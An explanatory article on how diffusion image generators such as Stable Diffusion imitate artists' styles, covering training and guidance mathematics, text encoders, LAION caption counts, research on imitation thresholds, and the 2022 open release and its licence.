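# Style mimicry by image generators and the open-weight diffusion models that made it widespread

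## How diffusion models make pictures, and what imitating a style means

A text-to-image model is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most of the leading ones are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and make a new image by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. Many prompts name an artist, and the resulting picture often has that artist's recognisable manner without copying any one work. This is called style mimicry, and it became common within weeks of 22 August 2022, when Stability AI and its research partners released the weights of the Stable Diffusion model. Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it or train it further. Many living artists objected, and disputes over consent, credit, pay and copyright continue in December 2026.

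Stable Diffusion is a good model to explain the method with, because its developers published both the design and a description of the training.

### Training

The design is latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) presented in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* as a way to reduce the computation diffusion requires. Earlier models worked directly on pixels, and training the best of them often took hundreds of days of graphics-processor time, much of it spent on detail that nobody can see. Rombach and colleagues first trained a separate pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that restores it. The diffusion model works only on the compressed form, called the latent.

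According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the model, the encoder divides height and width by eight and keeps four numbers for each remaining position. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which is 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. Some detail is lost, but not much. Rombach and colleagues tried dividing height and width by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32 and got the best results at 4 and 8. Training was slow with less compression, and at 32 the encoder threw away too much.

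One step of training then goes as follows. The training program takes an image with its caption and encodes the image to a latent, z₀. It picks a step number t at random, between 1 and some maximum T, and draws a block of random numbers ε the same size as the latent. This is the noise. It mixes the two by a recipe from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

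Here ᾱ_t is a fixed number that falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. At low t the latent is slightly grainy, and at t = T hardly anything of it remains. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000. The network at the centre of the model, the denoiser, receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption, and outputs a guess at the noise. The program measures how wrong the guess was, nudges the weights so that the error would have been a little smaller, and goes on to the next image. Over the whole run, training minimises

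L = E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

in which ε is the noise that the program really added and ε_θ(z_t, t, c) is the denoiser's prediction of it. The subscript θ stands for the denoiser's weights, z_t for the noisy latent, t for the step and c for the caption in numerical form. The double bars with the exponent mean: take the difference at every position, square it, add up the squares. E means the average over images with their captions, over step numbers and over draws of noise.

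Suppose one of the 16,384 numbers has a clean value of 0.5, the noise at that position is −1.0, and ᾱ_t is 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1.0) = −0.2. If the denoiser predicts noise of −0.9, the squared error there is 0.01. Predicting the noise also gives an estimate of the picture, because the mixing formula can be solved for the clean value. Here the result is (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.425, fairly close to the true value of 0.5.

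The loss has no term for style or for artists. Anything in the caption that helps predict the noise reduces the error, and an artist's name helps if the pictures captioned with it look alike. Training adjusts one shared set of weights rather than storing each picture separately. A model can still reproduce a particular training image almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation, and CompVis acknowledges "some degree of memorization" of images that occur more than once in the training data.

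### Generation and guidance

To make a picture, the program starts from a latent of random numbers. The denoiser predicts the noise in it, given the prompt, and the program removes part of that noise. The program then repeats the process on the slightly cleaner latent. In Ho and colleagues' sampling procedure, it also adds a little fresh noise after every step but the last. After the final step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, while CompVis evaluated Stable Diffusion with 50. A different random start gives a different picture for the same prompt, so users usually make several and choose.

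Left like this, the pictures tend to follow the prompt loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Their models took a class label, such as a breed of dog, instead of a caption. During training they replaced the label with a blank for some randomly chosen examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a label and without. The same trick works with captions: for the later Stable Diffusion 1 checkpoints the developers blanked 10% of them. At generation time the program asks for both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them. In the form that *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives, with the symbols used above,

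ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

where ∅ is the blank caption, s is the guidance scale and ε̃ is the prediction that the program actually uses. Suppose that at one position the denoiser predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At s = 1 the result is 0.30, the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At s = 7.5, the value in CompVis's sample code, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.)

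Guidance makes the images less varied. Rombach and colleagues measured this with two standard scores on a model that generates images of objects from a fixed list of classes. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that could pass for real ones, and recall is roughly the share of the real images' variety that the generated ones cover. Guidance at a scale of 1.5 raised precision from 0.71 to 0.87 and lowered recall from 0.62 to 0.48. If a prompt contains an artist's name, guidance magnifies whatever the name contributes to the prediction, so the output may well look more typical of the artist than most of the artist's own pictures do.

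The design of image generators has changed since 2022. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *i1* that most leading systems now use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, as the denoiser, and train it by flow matching. Flow matching trains the network to predict the direction from random noise to a finished image instead of the noise itself, and it produces good pictures in fewer steps (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). Little has changed for imitation, though. The baseline model on which Zeng and colleagues tested designs for i1, their own generator, still works on latents, takes its instructions from encoded text, and uses guidance, at a scale of 12.

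### From words to numbers

The c in the loss comes from a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI built for a different purpose. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, the encoders were trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors, and mismatched ones dissimilar vectors. Words that appear beside a certain look on the web, including artists' names, therefore get vectors that carry information about that look. The developers of Stable Diffusion kept this encoder fixed and trained the denoiser to use its output through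 cross-attention layers, which let each region of the latent draw on the relevant parts of the prompt. Newer models have mostly replaced CLIP with language models. The captions are changing too. Zeng and colleagues had another model write a new paragraph about every training image, and such a description can easily leave out who made the picture.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

People use these models in two ways, and much of the later argument depends on which one they use. With a hosted service, such as Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the user sends a prompt and gets an image back, while the weights stay on the company's computers. The company can refuse a prompt that names a living painter, record who asked for what, or quickly replace the model.

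Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without going through a company. CompVis's instructions for Stable Diffusion include a setting for graphics cards with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, so a home gaming computer is enough. No one else sees the prompts. A filter that comes with the software is code that the user can delete, and if the developer later withdraws the model, copies already downloaded keep working.

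Zeng and colleagues complain that developers of leading models often publish the weights without disclosing the training data. i1 was their attempt to publish everything. Without that disclosure, an artist has no list to check for her work. But Stable Diffusion 1's model card points to a website where anyone can search the training images.

### Style before prompts

Software could imitate a painter's style well before it could take a text prompt. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) rendered a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the styles of Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky, using one painting by each. Their technique, neural style transfer, works quite differently from a diffusion model.

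Gatys and colleagues used an existing object-recognition network rather than training a generator. They measured how the network's filters, each of which responds to some visual feature, reacted to an image. They represented content by the responses in one of the higher layers, which reflect what is in the scene and where. They represented style by correlations between filters, multiplying each pair's responses at every position and adding up the products over the whole image. These sums record which features occur together but not where. They then started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until its content responses were close to the photograph's and its style correlations were close to the painting's, using weights to set how much each counted.

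So the user had to supply both pictures, and the result was always a repainted version of the photograph. A diffusion model needs neither picture when someone uses it. It can generate a new scene, and it draws on however many of the artist's works were in its training data.

Diffusion models can also capture more of what counts as style. *DiffSim* (2024), a paper on measuring image similarity, reports a common definition of style as the global characteristics of an artist or movement, including colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. The correlations of Gatys and colleagues capture colour and brushwork reasonably well but discard composition by design. A diffusion model can pick up all four. It can also pick up what an artist habitually paints, since nothing in its loss separates style from subject. Gatys and colleagues conceded that "image content and style cannot be completely disentangled"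 even with their own method, and a diffusion model has no setting for trying to separate them.

### Four things that go by the name of imitation

Complaints about image generators often treat several separate issues as one. An invented painter, Ilse Marren, can help show the differences. She paints harbours at dusk with a palette knife, sets the horizon high and runs a black-green shadow through everything. Her best-known canvas shows a ferry stranded at low tide, with three gulls on the rail. She also illustrates children's books about a fox in a yellow raincoat.

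Somebody asks a model for a tram in the snow in the style of Ilse Marren, and gets a tram with knife marks, a high horizon and black-green shadows. Marren never painted a tram. This is style mimicry, and no single canvas of hers would prove it; one would have to know a fair number of them to see the resemblance. (A gull on the tram's roof would surprise nobody, given how her style and her subjects go together in the training data.)

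Another user types a few words about a ferry, and the model returns her ferry, with the three gulls in the same places. The model has reproduced a single picture, and comparing the two images side by side is enough to show it. Rombach and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody yet fully understood how far diffusion models reveal their training images in this way.

A third user makes a convincing photograph of Marren herself at a café table. It resembles none of her paintings, but the model has reproduced her likeness, the recognisable appearance of a real person. Similarly, a glossy 3D rendering of the fox in the yellow raincoat shows none of her palette-knife work, but a child who has the books will still recognise the fox. U.S. officials already treat likeness and style as separate matters. The first part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers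 "digital replicas", realistic imitations of individual people. According to the Library of Congress (2024), the Office recommended a new federal law against knowingly distributing unauthorised replicas, and took up the deliberate imitation of an artist's style as a further topic.

A user can type Marren's name without imitating her. If the training data held hardly any of her work, the prompt gives a generic harbour. A user who describes the knife marks and the high horizon may also come close to her manner without typing her name. One can test how much of a trace the name leaves in the picture. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, assembled 1.95 million generated images covering 110 artists to test whether software can identify the artist named in the prompt from the image alone.

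An artist's name can also be put on the finished picture, which is a different kind of harm. The fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski's name was for a time among the most popular in prompts. PC Gamer's *Popular fantasy artist claims AI has ripped him off more than Picasso* reports that some people generated images in his style and signed them with his name, so that viewers could no longer tell which works were originals. Stable Diffusion's developers had anticipated something like this. Their model card lists impersonating people without their consent as misuse, along with sharing copyrighted material in breach of its terms, but it does not list imitating another artist's style.

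## How an artist's name in a prompt produces that artist's style

An artist's name affects the image through two networks, the text encoder and the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion 1, the encoder had been trained on OpenAI's undisclosed collection of images and the denoiser on web images indexed by the nonprofit LAION, so when a name works, it is not obvious which network is responsible. A change of encoder in November 2022 provided an accidental and rather messy test of this.

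### From the prompt to the picture

In the earlier example of a tram in the snow in the style of Ilse Marren, the software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or word fragments from a fixed list of roughly 49,000. "Tram" and "snow" are probably single tokens, but a rare surname usually breaks into two or three fragments. The software then adds a marker at each end and pads the sequence to a standard length of 77 tokens.

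Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, which is the same wherever the token appears. The text encoder passes these vectors through 12 blocks. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes each block as having a self-attention layer, which mixes information between positions, and a small network that processes the vectors further. Each position can receive information from earlier positions but not from later ones. By the last block, the vector for the final token of "Marren" can reflect the "Ilse" before it, which helps distinguish her from other Marrens. The end marker's vector can reflect the whole prompt. Her name can't affect the vector for "snow" in this prompt because "snow" comes first, but it could in "an Ilse Marren painting of snow".

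The resulting 77 vectors are the c in the training loss given earlier. They enter the denoiser through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues define as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

with Q = φ(z_t) · W_Q, K = c · W_K and V = c · W_V

Here φ(z_t) is the denoiser's working representation of the noisy latent, with one row for each image position. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, which the denoiser learns in training, produce a "query" for every image position and a "key" and a "value" for every token. QKᵀ contains a score for each pairing of an image position with a token, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output at that position is the weighted sum of the tokens' values.

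Suppose only three tokens matter. At a position in the sky, the scores after division by √d are 0.5 for "tram", 1.0 for "snow" and 2.0 for "Marren". Softmax turns these into weights of 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63, so the output there is mostly the value vector for "Marren", which might push the denoiser towards knife marks and a black-green shadow. On the side of the tram, the scores might be 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. "Tram" then gets a weight of 0.63 and "Marren" 0.23, so her name still influences how the tram looks. Stable Diffusion 1 has sixteen cross-attention layers, so over 50 steps the name enters the calculation 800 times.

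The text encoder stayed fixed, so training on LAION's pictures could change only how the denoiser used the vectors for an artist's name, not the vectors themselves.

### Words for the subject and words for the style

The attention weights also show which parts of an image a word acts on. In *The Cow of Rembrandt*, Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) used these weights to test whether a model separates subject from style, given that nothing in its training marks the difference. They ran SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, on 16,000 prompts that combined 80 subjects, such as a giraffe or a bed, with 50 styles (23 artists and 27 movements) in four wordings. For each image, they summed the subject word's attention weights over layers and steps to make a heatmap, and did the same for the style word. In the main analysis, they kept only the pixels where a heatmap reached 0.4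 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ferrara and colleagues measured the overlap between two words as the area of the picture that both cover, divided by the area that at least one covers. If the subject word covers 30% of the picture and the style word 40%, and they share 10%, the overlap is 10/60, or 0.17. Because any two words in a prompt overlap somewhat, they subtracted the subject–style overlap from the average overlap between either of these words and the rest of the prompt. A positive difference means that the subject and style words overlap less with each other than they do, on average, with the rest of the prompt.

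On average the difference was positive, and the subject–style overlap was 0.64 standard deviations below the baseline. The subject word typically acted on the object, and the style word on the background and textures. But the difference varied a lot, from 0.43 for giraffes to 0.03 for people. Among artists it ranged from 0.35 for Dürer to −0.07 for Rembrandt, the only artist with a negative average. Van Gogh's average was 0.12. Given the prompt "A cow with Rembrandt style", SDXL put clothes on the cow, and "Rembrandt" acted partly on the clothes. When the prompt asked for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, the image also included a woman.

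So an artist's name can bring in the subjects they painted as well as their style. The average result is harder to interpret. A heatmap shows where the denoiser gave weight to a word, but not how the word changed the image there. The text encoder also mixes the words before the denoiser receives them, so when the style comes first in the prompt, the vector for "giraffe" may contain information from "Dürer". The differences were stable across the four wordings, which suggests that this mixing did not matter much. The paper's explanation of one exception seems shaky. When the subject was "person", Rembrandt's name overlapped with it unusually little, and Ferrara and colleagues suggest that his many self-portraits tied his name to faces. But one would expect that to increase the overlap.

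### The captions that LAION collected

LAION built its datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION looked for images with alt text, the short description that a page can attach to a picture, and used that text as the caption. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, lists 5.85 billion captioned images, 2.3 billion of them with English captions. The captions therefore include an artist's name only where someone typed it into the alt text. A shop that sells prints has good reason to include the name, but a fan who reposts a painting may not bother.

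The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 started with images that had English captions. For the last three checkpoints, they used about 600 million images that an automatic scorer had rated at least 5 for visual appeal. In late August 2022, the blogger Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison made a small part of this data searchable. Their sample consisted of the 12,096,835 images rated 6 or higher (Willison, 2022, *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*), about 2% of the 600 million and 0.5% of the full English set (Baio, 2022, *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*). More than a million of them came from Pinterest and nearly 700,000 from Fine Art America, which sells prints and posters.

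Baio and Willison then counted how many captions contained each of about 1,800 artists' names. Thomas Kinkade came first with 9,268, and only three of the top 25 artists were still alive. James Gurney's name appeared in 73 captions. Greg Rutkowski's name, which was very popular in prompts, appeared in 15.

The 15 captions naming Rutkowski came from a small sample, which partly explains how his name could work so well with so few. If his name was equally common in the rest of the data, it would appear in about 750 captions among the 600 million images and nearly 3,000 in the whole English set. The real figures may well be lower, because the sample contained the most attractive pictures and polished fantasy paintings probably score well for attractiveness.

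The counts also measure how often an artist's name appears in captions, not how many of the artist's pictures are in the sample. Willison searched the captions for exact names, so his count for Rutkowski left out any painting whose caption did not name him and included any photograph of him that was captioned with his name. Stan Lee had the highest count among the comic-book artists, although he was a writer. The sample also does not show what OpenAI's text encoder had learned from its own 400 million images.

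### What happened when the encoder changed

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022 with a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed with the company's support, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Users soon found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer gave the result they wanted. Willison (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* that people had used the name to get high-quality fantasy art. Many of them would have been satisfied if the name had produced dramatic light and dragons, even without a close match to Rutkowski's own style.

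The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* describes accusations of censorship over the removal of sexual images from the training data, and suspicions that the company had blocked artists' names or deleted their works. A group called Unstable Diffusion was planning a crowdfunding campaign for models without restrictions. Meyer (2022), in Fortune's *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that the company wanted to avoid legal action. Some users liked the new version and found it better at interpreting prompts and producing photographic images.

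Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge that "there has been no specific filtering of artists here," as PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) reports. He blamed the change of encoder. According to The Decoder, he wrote on Discord that "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," and users who wanted them back would have to train the model further.

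Besides changing the encoder, Stability AI had trained a new denoiser on a different selection of LAION's images, so this is weaker evidence that the encoder had carried the association between Rutkowski's name and his style. The images had been through a strict filter for adult content. The model card for version 2.1, which Microsoft hosts in its model catalogue, gives a cut-off of 0.1 for the detector's "unsafe" score and calls it conservative. Stability AI later acknowledged that the filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the data. The filter could easily have removed paintings of people too.

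Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December, keeping OpenCLIP but loosening the filter and training the model further. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that these changes made many old prompts work again and made the model much better at art styles. Since the encoder was the same, at least part of the earlier loss must have come from the data or the amount of training. The announcement does not mention Rutkowski, so it is unclear whether prompts with his name worked better too.

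By Mostaque's own account, the contents of OpenAI's dataset were unknown, so his remark about its artists was at best an inference from how the encoder behaved. His explanation also leaves out the role of the denoiser, which makes the pictures. The denoiser in version 1 had learned to do this from LAION's images, and if these had included nothing like Rutkowski's work, no vector the text encoder produced for his name could have led to his style.

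Both networks probably contributed. OpenAI's encoder may have given his name a distinctive vector, close to the vectors for similar artists and for fantasy art in general, so that the denoiser could learn his style from relatively few of his pictures. With a less informative vector, the same pictures may not have been enough. This would fit with Willison's example of a prompt that worked very well in version 2, which names Salvador Dalí, a far more famous painter. A proper test would be to train the same denoiser twice on the same pictures, once with each encoder.

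The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* gives a rival account, claiming that Stability AI had deleted famous modern artists' names from the captions while keeping their pictures. If so, neither OpenCLIP nor the new denoiser could have learned the names properly, and the change of encoder would explain very little. Baio's counts show that LAION's published captions did contain such names, so Stability AI would have had to remove them itself, which is hard to reconcile with Mostaque's denial.

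Causal tracing is a more direct way to look for the association. The method, which *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* adapted to diffusion models, measures how much each internal component contributes to a visual attribute such as style. Researchers disrupt the information about the attribute, restore one component at a time, and check whether the attribute returns to the picture. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) compares several models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, restoring a single state in the text encoder brought the attribute back, and changing that state was a quick way to edit the model. In the denoiser, knowledge of visual attributes was spread over many layers. SDXL has two text encoders, and there was no such state in either.

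This confirms that information about a style has to pass through the encoder, as the model's design implies, but it does not mean that the encoder contains the style's appearance. Version 2.1 had the same kind of control point as 1.5 but a different encoder, so the control point alone cannot explain why Rutkowski's name worked in one version and failed in another.

Later models make the encoder look less decisive. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 typically combine CLIP with T5, a Google language model that is better at syntax and spelling. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* reports that artists' names often had little or no effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, which produced nearly the same photorealistic style with or without a name. So including CLIP is not enough to make names work. Training captions that omit the artist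 or the deliberate removal of artists' work could explain this result, but the test cannot distinguish between them.

### How many pictures a model needs

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many training images of an artist or person the denoiser needs before the model, given the name, produces a recognisable imitation. They call this minimum the imitation threshold. Ideally, they would train a new model for each number of images tested, but they estimate that this could cost 10 million dollars. Instead, they compared many artists and people who appear in different numbers of images in existing models' training data.

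The researchers used four sets of 400 names: classical artists, modern artists, celebrities and politicians. They searched the training captions for each name and then checked the pictures, because on average only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person or artist showed that person or the artist's work. They checked paintings against the artist's works on WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. About a quarter of the images they looked for were no longer online.

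Then they generated pictures. Five prompts per name, such as "A painting in the style of" followed by the artist, with 200 random starts each, gave 1,000 images. The imitation score is the average similarity between these and the ten training images that resemble them most, using one network for faces and another, CSD, for style. Verma and colleagues arranged the names by number of training images and applied a change-detection algorithm, which looks for points where the average of a sequence shifts. They took the first such point as the threshold. To see how stable it was, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times on random subsets of the names, and averaged the results:

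| Model | Training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B, English | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B, English | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The paper summarises these as a range of 200 to 700 images. The margins of 1 to 5 images in its table describe the precision of the average over 1,000 repeats, and individual repeats varied much more. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the text gives 304 ± 56 for classical artists, 208 ± 26 for modern artists and 399 ± 85 for celebrities.

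In every model, imitating a celebrity took more images than imitating a politician. Verma and colleagues suggest that group photographs are the reason, since among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians appeared alone in about twice as many as celebrities did. The reality-television personality Cacee Cobb had 706 images but was alone in only six, and the model imitated her poorly.

Names below the threshold with high scores were more worrying, because a limit meant to protect people would fail for them. Most belonged to people who also went by another name. The actor Thandiwe Newton had 172 images under that spelling and a score of 0.26, while people with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 images were under "Thandie Newton". The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa had 19 images under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa". Anyone who uses such counts to judge whether a model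 can imitate an artist would have to search for every name the artist goes by.

Verma and colleagues also checked their automatic scores against human judgement. Fifteen people rated 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities for similarity to the real person, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scores. When ratings of 3 or more out of 5 counted as imitation, the threshold classified 82.5% of the celebrities correctly. For style, one art expert rated five pictures for each of 20 artists. The correlation was 0.91, and the agreement was 95%, or 19 of the 20 artists. The scores evidently reflect similarities that people can see, but one expert's ratings don't show how far other experts would agree about style.

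The preprint of *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) reported thresholds of 200 to 600 images and concluded that models cannot imitate anything with fewer than 200, although its own table listed art-style thresholds from 112 to 241. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, it put the threshold at 112 for classical artists and 198 for modern ones. The journal version, with the same data and model, raised these to 304 and 208, which reversed their order. The description of the score had changed from a comparison with all of an artist's training images to a comparison with the ten closest, and the journal version averaged over repeats. Because a threshold can nearly triple when researchers revise the method, these figures are rough guides at best.

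#### The later training test

For the journal version, Verma and colleagues also tested the threshold by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 further. They chose ten politicians who had become well known only after the model's release, and trained it on 50 to 800 pictures of each, mixed with 10,000 random LAION images. Their target was a score of 0.26, the average for politicians above the threshold in the original model. The average score reached 0.26 at 250 pictures, close to their estimated threshold of 234 for version 1.4, and they concluded that their thresholds were accurate.

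That seems too strong. The scores rose gradually, from 0.07 with 50 pictures to 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.31 with 500. There was no jump at 250, although the method assumes that imitation appears rather suddenly. The estimate of 234 is the preprint's figure for politicians, and the journal version revised the figures for the neighbouring versions 1.1 and 1.5 to 284 and 302. The test also included no artists, and 250 pictures among 10,250 is about one in 41, whereas in the original training data it would have been about one in nine million.

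OpenAI had trained CLIP by early 2021, before most of these politicians were widely known, so its text encoder had probably learned little about their names. The model could still imitate them after further training. A strong prior association in the encoder may make learning easier, but it does not seem necessary.

#### What the assumptions leave open

The comparison between artists rests on three assumptions. The first is that two artists with the same number of images would get about the same score. Verma and colleagues support this by showing that the average difference between names with similar counts was nearly zero. But positive and negative differences cancel out in an average, so it would be close to zero even if individual artists differed widely. Imitating a painter with a simple, unmistakable style may take fewer images than imitating one who changed style every decade.

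The second assumption is that nothing else affects both the number of images and the score. An artist famous enough to occur often in LAION probably also occurred often in the OpenAI data used to train the text encoder, but the study counts only the LAION images. Some of their apparent effect could therefore come from the encoder's training. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher thresholds for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to its different encoder, and the preprint reports that thresholds for politicians were almost the same in versions 1.1 to 1.5, which share an encoder. But those versions also share their main training data, and 2.1 had different data as well as a different encoder, so the comparison can't separate the two effects, as with Rutkowski.

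The method also assumes that every image of a person or artist contributes equally. To test this, Verma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 20 random sets of 400 pictures for each of five politicians, and the scores hardly varied. But large random sets will contain similar mixtures of good and bad pictures, so this result is weak evidence about single images. The finding about group photographs suggests that some pictures are much more useful than others.

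The thresholds therefore describe sets of artists and don't show whether a model can imitate a particular artist. They also apply only to the original training, and a user can teach a finished model a new style with far fewer pictures. Still, they help explain Rutkowski's case. If the 15 captions in Baio and Willison's sample do correspond to about 750 among the 600 million images, and 60% of those images showed his work, Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on about 450 of his pictures. That is well above its threshold of roughly 210 for modern artists. It is also above the threshold of 292 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so on this estimate his name should have produced his style there too, unless the filter had removed many of his paintings.

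## What the open release of Stable Diffusion changed

In August 2022, Stable Diffusion's developers released the model as a file that people could download to their own computers. People who disliked version 2 could therefore go back to version 1, whereas the companies behind DALL-E 2 and Midjourney decided which versions their customers could use.

### From a research project to a public download

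Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who had co-written the latent diffusion paper, led the work. Rombach belonged to CompVis, which had moved from Heidelberg to LMU Munich, and Esser had joined Runway, a video-editing software company. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, LAION and the open research collective EleutherAI supported them, and the model was trained on Stability AI's cluster of 4,000 A100 graphics processors. CompVis reports that training used 256 of the processors for a total of 150,000 processor-hours, or a little over 24 days. It cost about $600,000, which is a lot for a university group but not for a technology company.

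The release came in two stages. In the second week of August, just over a thousand researchers got access to the weights, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Their terms allowed only research and forbade them to share the weights. At the same time, more than 10,000 testers without access to the weights were using the model through a bot on Stability AI's server on the chat platform Discord, making 1.7 million images a day.

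The second stage was the public release, for which Esser (2022, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*) replaced the research terms with a licence dated 22 August that let anyone copy, change and share the model or build a business on it.

### Access to the closed services

OpenAI had previewed DALL-E 2 in April and was letting people in slowly. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Each user got 50 free prompts in the first month and 15 a month after that. Another 115 prompts cost $15, or about 3 cents an image. OpenAI refused attempts to create the likeness of public figures, rejected uploaded pictures with realistic faces, and used software and staff to watch for misuse. Its list of safety measures included nothing about artists' styles.

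Midjourney opened to everyone about a week later, but only through Discord. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney*, users got 25 free prompts, then paid $10 a month for 200 or $30 for unlimited use. Their images appeared in a public gallery unless they paid for a $600-a-year company plan. The service could already imitate styles, and a reporter for Vice found it "quite good at making surreal pastiche".

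Once Stable Diffusion was public, anyone with a suitable computer could use it without an invitation, account or payment. Like the earlier Discord bot, it lacked DALL-E 2's filter on public figures. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) collected 14 million images that people had made with the bot in August 2022. More than 65,000 of them came from prompts that included "Donald Trump".

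### What people could download

The download consisted of the weights, the code to run them, a model card and the licence. Willison put the size of the weights at about 4.2 gigabytes, which is consistent with the number of parameters. The denoiser has 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million. At four bytes per parameter, the two take up 3.9 gigabytes, and the image encoder and decoder account for most of the rest. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the result as "a single file that compresses the visual information of humanity".

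The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card, preferably one from Nvidia, and took a few seconds to make a 512-by-512-pixel image. People whose computers couldn't run it could use it on Stability AI's DreamStudio website or on several other sites that hosted it.

Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, listed what other people had made for the model within a week of its release: a free graphical interface, instructions for running it on Apple's M1 computers, and a demonstration of a Photoshop plugin. The demonstration's prompt for a dog on a hill path included "studio ghibli", more than two years before ChatGPT users widely shared Ghibli-style pictures online. Users could also start from an existing image instead of random noise. One turned a crude drawing of a domed city into a detailed painting, and another ran a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the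 model frame by frame to make it look like 3D animation.

Developers could build on Stable Diffusion without asking Stability AI for permission. Those using DALL-E 2 had to wait until November 2022 for OpenAI to open an API, and OpenAI still kept the weights private.

### The licence

Stable Diffusion's licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, belongs to a family called Responsible AI Licenses. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that these licences allow free use and redistribution of a model but restrict what people do with it. The Stable Diffusion licence is adapted from the one for BLOOM, a language model.

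The licence is free of charge, permanent and irrevocable. In return, users accept eleven restrictions. They may not use the model to break the law, exploit minors, harm others with false information, or defame or harass anyone. Others have little to do with pictures, such as the restrictions on interpreting medical results and predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or a model made from it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

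The restrictions do not mention artists, styles or copyright. Someone who imitates a living painter therefore breaks the licence only if the imitation also breaks a law or one of the general rules, such as the rule against harassment. The model card lists impersonation as misuse, but the restrictions do not mention it. The card also describes the model as "intended for research purposes only", while the licence allows people to sell what they make with it. In his notes to the release, Esser tries to reconcile these positions by permitting commercial products but advising against them without further safety measures.

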